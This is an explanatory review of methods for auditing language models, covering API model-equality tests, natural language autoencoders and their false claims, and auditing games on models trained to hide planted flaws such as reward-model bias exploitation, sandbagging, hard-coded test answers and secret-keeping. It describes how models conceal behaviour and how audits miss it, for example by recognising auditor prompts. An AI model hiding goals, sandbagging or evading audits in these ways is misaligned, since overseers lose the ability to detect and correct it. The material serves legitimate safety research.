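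Using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a range of modifications, including compression and a hidden statistical watermark in the text, with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A difference does not necessarily mean a worse model, because the size of the difference was only moderately related to the change in accuracy on coding tasks.

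The test could also detect fine-tuning. After Gao and colleagues briefly trained a Llama model on computer code, the test detected the change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time. This makes model B look somewhat artificial, because ordinary training tends to change a model's behaviour in many places, and a tester with the original model for comparison may detect a change without finding the trigger.

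*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a test that was better at detecting hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards, but neither it nor a test based on the same distance measure as Gao and colleagues' could reliably detect 8-bit compression of two small models, Gemma and Mistral. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found that one provider's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" did not match the official versions. It warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A provider would probably pass if it served the wrong model to one customer in a thousand, or if it recognised the auditor's prompts and used the advertised model for those.

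The auditor also needs trustworthy reference answers. For an open model, anyone with enough hardware can generate them. For a closed model, an auditor working on the developer's premises could generate them from the inspected weights, using the public service's system prompt and settings. The auditor could later compare them with answers bought through an ordinary account.

### Information that does not fit into words

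Even when an auditor has the right weights and a working NLA, the NLA can describe only what fits into a short English text. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 65,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 can carry at most 17 bits, so 500 tokens can carry at most 8,500, and readable English carries far less. An NLA therefore has to leave out some of the information in the activation, though much of the numerical precision may be irrelevant to what the model does.

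The NLAs for Claude leave 20–40% of the variance in activations unexplained. Nobody knows how much of this variance matters. It could be mostly noise, or it could include distinctions that the model uses but English has no convenient words for. Training raised the score for Claude Opus 4.6 only from 83% to 86% on a test of whether explanations contained the information needed to classify a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that some information may be hard to express "even for a perfect AV".

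Asking the model does not avoid the problem, since its answer is also text. The model may also lie, or notice something only because it was asked. If an auditor asks whether a conversation was a test, the model can reread the whole conversation and connect clues it had not connected before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that an AV is less able to do this, because it receives only one activation.

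Linear probes can recover some of the information that explanations omit. Experiments that change the prompt can show that a distinction affects the model's behaviour, even if nobody can name what the model represents.

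## Experiments on whether the explanations are true

Anyone with the transcript can check an NLA's claims about the text the model was processing, but there is no similar record for checking its claims about the model's thinking. Researchers have therefore mainly tested the claims about the text and debated how far the results apply to claims about thinking.

### How often claims about the text are false

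Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and judged whether the document supported each one, though it occasionally made errors. Claims about a document's theme were supported more often than claims that named a person or quoted a phrase. Most of the false claims were related to the document's subject.

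Claims that recurred across tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. An auditor can use this recurrence to choose which claims to follow up, but the ten explanations are not independent. The same AV generated them all from similar activations, so it could repeat the same mistake in each.

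The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate for four of the NLAs that Anthropic's team released for open models. One judge compared each claim with the source text. Another was given only the explanation and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

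| Model the NLA reads | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Correct continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

An explanation can evidently be very informative even when most of its claims are unsupported. One source text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of someone with the stage name Jonn Hart. The explanation correctly described the text as revealing a real name, but gave the wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

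These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. The judge compared claims only with the text before the activation, so it could mark a claim as unsupported when the claim correctly described what the model was about to write. In the couplet about the carrot, the judge could have counted "rabbit" as a confabulation even though the model went on to write that word.

Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three small open models using Anthropic's recipe. Unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, which did not happen with the Claude models. Similarly, in an experiment cited by Denamganaï, a judge considered 21% of an NLA's claims plausible after the warm start but only 7.6% at the end of training. The studies used different models, judges and definitions, so they may not really disagree. None of them found that the standard recipe makes false claims rarer.

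### Whether the reconstructor can catch a false claim

A claim that doesn't reflect the activation should not help the AR rebuild it. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. The error grew more when they deleted true claims than false ones, and more when they deleted false claims related to the text than unrelated false ones. These differences were noisy in individual transcripts, so the AR is unreliable for checking any single claim.

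Šekrst and Geld argue that the AR responds to closeness rather than truth. A false claim about the right dynasty moves the rebuilt vector closer to the original than a claim about football would, and true claims tend to move it closest. On this reading, truth affects the score only because true claims are usually closer.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims instead of deleting them. For each specific claim $c$ in an explanation $z$, Dingeto substituted a false alternative, left the rest of the text alone, and measured the change in the reconstruction score $r$:

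$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with the claim replaced, and $r$ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in its explanations, and only about 2% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing the whole explanation did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it. The AR therefore used the general meaning of the explanation but few of its details.

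The 2% figure is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto relies more on a comparison using linear probes, which recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. This suggests that themes are more reliable than details because the activation often contains the detail only faintly or not at all, and the AV fills it in with a guess.

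### Tests for hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations and translated them into French, and found little sign of a private code between the AV and the AR. Shuffling an explanation's passages also lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or summarising the text in two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove ordinary information, so the drop is not clear evidence of a code.

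These tests give evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but they could miss a consistent swap of meanings. If the AV always wrote "mouse" for "rabbit", the French version would contain "souris", and the AR could still decode it. A better test is to give the explanation to a reconstructor that was not trained with that AV.

Dingeto did this with toy models trained on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the AR came to rely on false wording as a private code. In the parts of the explanations that carried these codes, 53–89% of claims affected the original AR's reconstruction, but only 8–23% affected that of an independently trained AR. True claims still affected both ARs' reconstructions. Standard training can therefore produce private codes, though a toy model that fills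 in a fixed template may be more prone to them than an NLA that starts from a fluent language model.

### Steering a model with an edited explanation

Another way to test an explanation is to edit it and see whether the edit can change the model's behaviour. In the couplet experiment, which changed the rhyme about half the time, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced not only "rabbit" with "mouse" but also "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The AR turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference between them, $\Delta$, to the model's activation $h$ at the line break alone:

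$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the push relative to the length of the activation. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers also tried replacing the activation outright with the one the AR built from the edited explanation. This didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's when they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The replacement may have failed in Opus because the plan sits mainly at a different layer or is spread over several tokens, or because the AR's reconstruction wasn't good enough.

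The experiment shows that the AR turns the word "mouse" into a vector that affects the model much as a reader would expect. It gives weaker evidence that the AV correctly identified a plan about a rabbit. Even if the AV's explanation had been wrong about the rabbit, adding a "mouse" vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse". The best support for the AV's explanation is that researchers had already found the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a different method.

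In another experiment, the edit did not contain the desired answer. A system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those explanations and added the resulting vector at the last token of the formula. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. Because the edit changed only how the explanations described the incentive, it is hard to attribute the result to the edit promoting a particular word.

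Small changes to the prompt can alter whether Opus answers with an even number, and the experiment apparently does not replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the steering result as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influences the answer, but point out that the added vector may work like a new sentence in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. A representation of the instructions, or a simple tendency towards certain answers, could respond to the steering as a belief would.

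Whether the state counts as a belief may not matter much to an auditor. An auditor who finds that the model represents the reward, and that this affects its answer, has learned something important either way. The distinction matters more when an explanation attributes a motive to the model, because "trying to deceive the grader" and "following the formula in the prompt" call for different responses.

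### Telling a true statement from a near miss

Denamganaï tested whether a reader can use an explanation to reject a false statement. For each of about 95 real chatbot conversations, a language model wrote short true statements, for example about what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each statement by changing one or two facts. A judge read the NLA's explanation of an activation near the end of the conversation and picked the statement that the explanation best supported.

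False statements can sometimes be spotted without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations taken from other conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.615 with the right explanations for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.563 with the wrong ones. The right explanations therefore closed this share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score:

$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%$$

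With explanations from Gemma-3-12B, the judge closed about 25% of the gap. A judge that read the conversation instead closed 92–100%. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from. Using Qwen's explanations, the judge scored 0.857 when the rival statements were true of other conversations.

Denamganaï predicted this difference from how NLAs are trained. Training rewards an explanation for helping the AR reconstruct a single activation, but does not require the explanation to rule out similar but false descriptions. An activation oracle asked simply to describe the text did no better, closing 19% of the gap for Gemma.

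Private codes do not seem to be the main cause. When Denamganaï used Gemma's AR to compare Qwen's explanations with the candidate statements, it did about as well as Qwen's own AR. Gemma's AR beat Qwen's by 12 percentage points on Gemma's explanations, but Qwen's did better when Denamganaï reworded the true statements.

The judge scored nearly perfectly with the conversation partly because Denamganaï discarded any rival that a model reading the conversation failed to reject. An auditor who has the conversation would not need an NLA to check these facts. The experiment is useful mainly as a warning about how much detail the explanations lose.

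### When the transcript cannot settle the question

Denamganaï's other experiment looked at whether a hint caused the model's answer, which a transcript doesn't show. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Some prompts contained a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. Denamganaï asked the same question without the hint to find out whether the hint had changed the answer. In the comparison cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway, so the two kinds of transcript looked alike.

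A linear probe could partly tell them apart from the activation just before the answer. Its AUROC on two sets of questions was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and readers of the explanations closed at most 8% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

This is direct evidence that an NLA can leave out a fact about a model's processing that the activation contains. The evidence covers two small models and only one token position, and explanations of other tokens might have mentioned the hint. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of exactly this distinction.

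The opposite error, a false claim about the model's thinking, is harder to study. Šekrst and Geld, who ran no experiments, explain why the reconstruction score does not help. They imagine an explanation that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the AR to reconstruct the vector. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not lower the score much.

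Nobody has tested how often NLAs make this sort of error in general. All the claims in the deletion experiment were about the input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their confabulation results do not extend to claims about the model's thinking. They recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and checking them by other methods. In one case, attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence its output, supported an NLA's account of why Opus 4.6 had ignored a tool's result. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available in the cases where auditors most need them. If a model is strategically hiding a goal, nobody outside an experiment has a record of that goal to compare the explanation with.

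They propose separating the parts of an explanation that only identify an activation from those that describe its role, and treating each description as a hypothesis until it has passed a test. The auditor would edit the description and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the auditor would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model behaves as the description predicts. This would catch descriptions that have no effect. It would not fully solve the problem in the couplet experiment, where the added vector might have produced the predicted word whatever the model had been planning.

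Šekrst and Geld also want auditors to report the error rate for checkable claims and to treat it as a minimum for uncheckable ones. Treating it as a minimum seems too strong, because claims about a model's thinking aren't more likely to be false just because they are harder to check. Many of them, such as the claim that the model suspects it is being tested, are also closer to themes than to details like invented names or quotations, and the explanations are right about themes more often. The error rate for details is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular claim about the model's thinking is wrong.

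### Training for more accurate explanations

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way the AR is scored. The AR has to name a single vector, so its best guess is the average direction of all the activations that fit the explanation. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit explanation $z$. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero and the error is 2. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the AV gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

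In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, "horizontal" now helps because it rules out up. The AV's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise across many noise levels.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | The same, Flow-NLA |
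|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations also had fewer writing defects and were about as informative on most tests, though they were somewhat worse for predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to a request. Most claims still lacked support. Flow-NLA mainly prevented the increase in unsupported claims that came with standard training, keeping the rate near or below its level after the warm start. Much of the confabulation must therefore already be present before reinforcement learning begins. The new reward doesn't check claims against the text either, so a false claim can still be rewarded if it helps remove the noise.

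Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had finished normal training and trained them for 50 more steps with an extra reward for accuracy, judged by Claude Opus. Claude checked claims about the text against the text itself, and claims about what would come next against four continuations written by the model under study. Using continuations is fairer to a claim like "rabbit" than checking it against the earlier text alone. Specific, correct claims raised the score, errors lowered it, and vague remarks added almost nothing.

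The checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The NLAs got worse at mentioning concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations, but showed no other meaningful decline, including on evaluations modelled on auditing tasks. When Bazzani and Mossing had earlier penalised false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the penalty throughout called it an "academic event or presentation announcement" with a "likely university setting", which avoids the error but gives an auditor less information. The short final phase raised a vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

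The extra reward neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, so an NLA trained this way could make fewer visible mistakes about the text while remaining just as wrong about the model's thinking. Its explanations would then look more trustworthy than they are, and the error rate for checkable claims would be an even less reliable guide to the error rate for claims about the model's thinking.

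Dingeto tried rewarding the AV for claims that affect the reconstruction, but the AV raised its score by rearranging sentences and did no better in an independent audit. Dingeto therefore proposes RECAP, which changes the model under study instead. It trains small classifiers along with that model so that chosen content stays easy to read from the model's activations. An auditor can then check an explanation's claims about that content with a separate linear probe. In one test, an adversary rewrote false explanations to improve their reconstruction score and removed about 87% of the penalty for false claims. The probe still detected the false claims with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a model trained without RECAP.

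This test used Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and the chosen content was particular words in the text. A developer would also have to decide, before training the model, what to make readable. That might be possible for a concern as familiar as evaluation awareness, if someone could supply reliable labels for it, but it loses the NLA's main advantage, that the auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to look for.

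## Auditing experiments on models with planted behaviour

Researchers use exercises called auditing games to test auditing methods on models with planted flaws. A red team trains a flaw into a model and then trains the model to hide it. A blue team investigates the model without knowing the flaw, and the researchers grade its report against the planted flaw.

Researchers test whether a tool is useful by running the auditing game with and without it. The difference between the two success rates is the tool's uplift. Measuring it takes many attempts, and people can play each game only once because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start each audit with no memory of earlier ones, so most recent experiments use them as the auditors.

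### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic ran a game in which four human teams investigated the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that adds chocolate to recipes. Invented documents had taught the model that reward models share 52 biases, and further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it was seeking high scores from reward models in general, not just repeating 47 separate habits. After exploring freely, each team received one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

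The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth could only query the model and failed despite extensive efforts. The data seems to have mattered more than the weights, so the result is not clear evidence for white-box access. All three successful teams found the small set of documents that described the biases. They could then read the full list there, or ask the model for everything it knew about reward-model biases.

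Activations did help with finding those documents. One researcher on the fastest team found them in only 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active SAE features, and found one that responded to the documents about biases. Anthropic later found that semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, returned the same kind of documents for the same sentence. The SAE did have an advantage when the researchers started from the model's behaviour. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote that recipe included some about reward-model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

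The model's outputs also contained evidence. When Anthropic had it continue a text about an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about reward-model biases. At that rate, 20 continuations would include at least one such clue about 91% of the time. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of its outputs revealed something about the biases.

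These methods may fail against a model that is better trained to keep secrets. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, and both rates were close to zero after training against confession. A standard SAE still had a feature that became active when the rebuilt model exploited its biases, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers did not test whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's significance.

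Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the performance of only four teams. It also notes that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

### The same game with AI agents

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes Anthropic's first rerun of the game with an AI agent, in July 2025. The agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When another agent ran many of these investigations and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

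Winning again depended mainly on interpretability tools and semantic search. But the SAE helped only if its training data included the invented documents, so it may have been mainly a complicated way to search them. If so, it would be of little use to an auditor whose tools had never processed the relevant data.

For the NLA version of the game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE only on generic text. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because its knowledge did not cover the paper about the original game. The agent could always prompt the audited model, and the researchers varied whether it could also use the NLA, the SAE and a search of the training data.

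Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report succeeded only if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models; reporting a habit, such as the chocolate, was not enough. The researchers added a clause to the grading rules because the earlier version had given too little credit for evidence from activations. They adjusted the grader until it agreed with their own marks on 22 reports and then kept it fixed. The results are not comparable with the earlier 13% because both the agent and the grader had changed.

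| Training data the agent could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12–15% wins with the NLA, under 3% without it |
| All stages of training | The NLA raised the win rate, the SAE did not |
| Only the pretraining data, including the invented documents | Search worked well alone, the NLA did not help |

Agents did better with only the pretraining data than with all the training data. When they had all of it, they assumed that the flaw came from the later stages of training and mostly searched the data from those stages. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the relevant documents almost immediately, so the NLA was close to being a distraction.

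The NLA was therefore most valuable when the agent could not look up the cause, which Anthropic considers the more realistic situation. The improvement was large in relative terms, but at least 85% of these audits still failed. Repeating the audit would help. If each run succeeds 13% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1 - 0.87^5 \approx 50\%$$

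Somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the five.

The NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. The SAE showed features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

The comparison with the SAE is not quite even. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have drawn on what that model had learned from the invented documents as well as on the activations. A correct lead is useful to an auditor whichever source it came from, but the win rate does not measure how accurately NLAs read activations.

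### AuditBench

An auditing game with a single model tests a tool on only one flaw, planted in one way. AuditBench, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released in February 2026, covers 14 behaviours. For example, one model always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers.

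The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from example conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents, which described evaluations in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown it. The researchers then used one of two methods to stop the models confessing. In one, the model imitated answers that gave nothing away. In the other, training also penalised confessions, which produced better secret-keepers. Combining these choices gives

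$$14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56 \text{ models}$$

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It could always chat normally with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and an audit counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor made 16 attempts for each combination of model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

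| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The agent writes the first words of the model's answer, has the model write the user's next message, or has it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a prompt generator | A second model writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
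| User sampling with a prompt generator | The same, for conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a prompt generator | The same, for the first words of answers | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads the 50 most notable conversations from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| SAE, logit lens, activation oracle or another steering vector | Reads or changes activations | Below the three prompt generators |

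The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives a list of the words that score highest at that point. Each configuration had 896 audits, so each rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points even if all the audits were independent. The three sampling tools without prompt generators therefore made no detectable difference, while the prompt generators clearly did.

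Chat alone was enough for behaviours that appear in almost every answer, such as flattery and self-promotion. Tools mattered more for behaviours that depend on the subject or the user. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. On the easiest version to audit, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle. Prefilling and text completion with prompt generators each reached 15, so here the best black-box tools worked about as well as the best tool that reads activations.

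None of the white-box tools helped with the models that lavish praise on Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a prompt generator exposed this behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

AuditBench is good evidence that varied prompting can beat several established white-box tools. It does not show how an NLA would compare, because Anthropic did not publish the method until May. Of the tools tested, activation oracles are the most similar to NLAs, and they were among the two best white-box tools.

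### Why good tools did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by running each tool on a model and asking a judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents often didn't use the tool they were given. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. When they could prefill the model's response, they often used words the model would probably have written anyway. A prompt generator solves much of this problem because one request produces a batch of varied tests.

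Tools could also mislead agents. Models under honesty steering often confessed to bad behaviours they did not have, and agents spent time investigating these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours.

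Finally, agents sometimes saw the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. For a model that hard-codes test answers, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking how the model handled test cases. They made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries directly described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

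A more capable agent might make fewer of these mistakes, so the gap could shrink without any change to the tools. The results also depend on how much work goes into presenting a tool's output. The researchers had to filter the output of the SAE and the activation oracle in several ways because it was too long and noisy for the agent.

### Why the training method changes the result

The averages hide large differences between the four groups of models:

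| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | White-box tools, on average | Black-box tools with prompt generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone | Up to 86.6% |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | 3.5 points below chat alone | Up to 82.6% |
| Conversations | Imitation | About the same as chat alone | Modest gains |
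| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

The models trained on documents were given thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour. If an auditor gives such a model the opening of a report about PRISM-4, the model may continue it with one of those descriptions. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the success of text completion is consistent with this training format. The models trained on conversations were given examples of the behaviour but no descriptions of it, so text completion and activation readers probably had less to recover.

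It is less clear why penalising confessions also made white-box tools less useful. The tools may have suited the easier models better, because the researchers had developed them on 12 models that had learned secrecy only by imitation. On the hardest group of models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

A real chatbot learns from example conversations, and its pretraining data may also include articles about how chatbots behave. Nobody knows which of the four groups best represents a future model that hides a flaw, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on all of them.

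### Finding a secret the model uses

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared the two kinds of method on a narrower problem. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another gives advice that assumes the user is a woman, or a man, but claims not to know the user's gender. A third follows an encoded instruction in the prompt but refuses to reveal the instruction.

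The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It had to guess the secret from the output of one technique rather than carry out an investigation, so it could not neglect or misuse the tool.

Prefilling was among the best techniques for all three kinds of secret. The researchers started the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. The logit lens and SAEs consistently beat simple baselines but were less effective than prefilling. This ranking makes sense for a secret that fits into a few words, because a successful prefill gives the secret in plain English, while the logit lens and the SAE produce lists of words or features that a small model must then interpret.

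Prefilling and user sampling need only inputs and outputs, but not everyone with a chat window could have used them. Many commercial interfaces don't let customers write part of the model's answer or have the model write the user's message. An outside auditor would have to ask the developer for that access, though it reveals far less than access to the weights would.

### Detecting a hidden ability

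Black-box methods did much worse when the UK AI Security Institute studied sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models. Two of them performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

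The auditors spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using linear probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging.

Transcripts were misleading because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers. The sandbagging models' mistakes therefore looked like those a less capable model would naturally make. Probes for deception were more informative, and correctly identified one sandbagging model across many tests. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors found it hard to judge how far to trust the scores.

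The best technique was to train the suspect model briefly on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. With this technique and another 80 hours, the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider such training more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. They warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that sandbags for reasons of its own.

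Ordinary black-box testing failed in the game, but this technique works with only a fine-tuning interface, so the game is poor evidence for reading activations in particular.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If the auditor also has the model from before the suspicious training, comparing the two can narrow the search considerably. Researchers call this model diffing. One version of it needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and calculate, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary,

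$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $\ell^v$ is the score a model gives to $v$ as the next token. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then finds the tokens that appear on these lists most often. A typical run covers the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which produces 30,000 lists.

On the Llama version of the chocolate model, the most frequent tokens included "AI", "Kotlin" and "chocolate", although the web text was unrelated to the planted biases. The tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. With Spanish or multilingual text, the method also found colour words, which match a bias about answers in Spanish.

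This first step is impressive and needs few resources, but matching tokens to a list of known biases is easier than working out the biases from the tokens. An auditor who sees the token "Kotlin" would know to look at code in that programming language, but not that the model believes graders dislike one particular feature of it. The auditor would then have to test the model's behaviour on Kotlin code.

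Comparing weights is another option. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the difference between two weight matrices as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

$$W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $\sigma$ is the size of a pattern, and the vectors $u$ and $v$ describe its direction. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that keeping only the first pattern can preserve a planted behaviour while removing most of the effect of the training that hides it. The auditor can then question the modified model, which is less able to conceal the behaviour.

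*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested the SVD method on AuditBench against a black-box method, adversarial decoding. Adversarial decoding exaggerates the differences between the original and new models' token scores during text generation, so the new model's answers include words it would normally be very unlikely to write. The SVD method did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for those trained on conversations. Adversarial decoding matched the SVD method's performance, and it also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the original model.

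Simpler black-box comparisons can also compete with white-box ones. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model that looked for differences between two models did about as well as a method based on SAEs, and usually described them in more abstract terms. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents with access to both models beat agents with access to one when the change was subtle. When these agents examined a model with a secret behaviour, however, they found real differences from the original model but missed the one its makers had intended.

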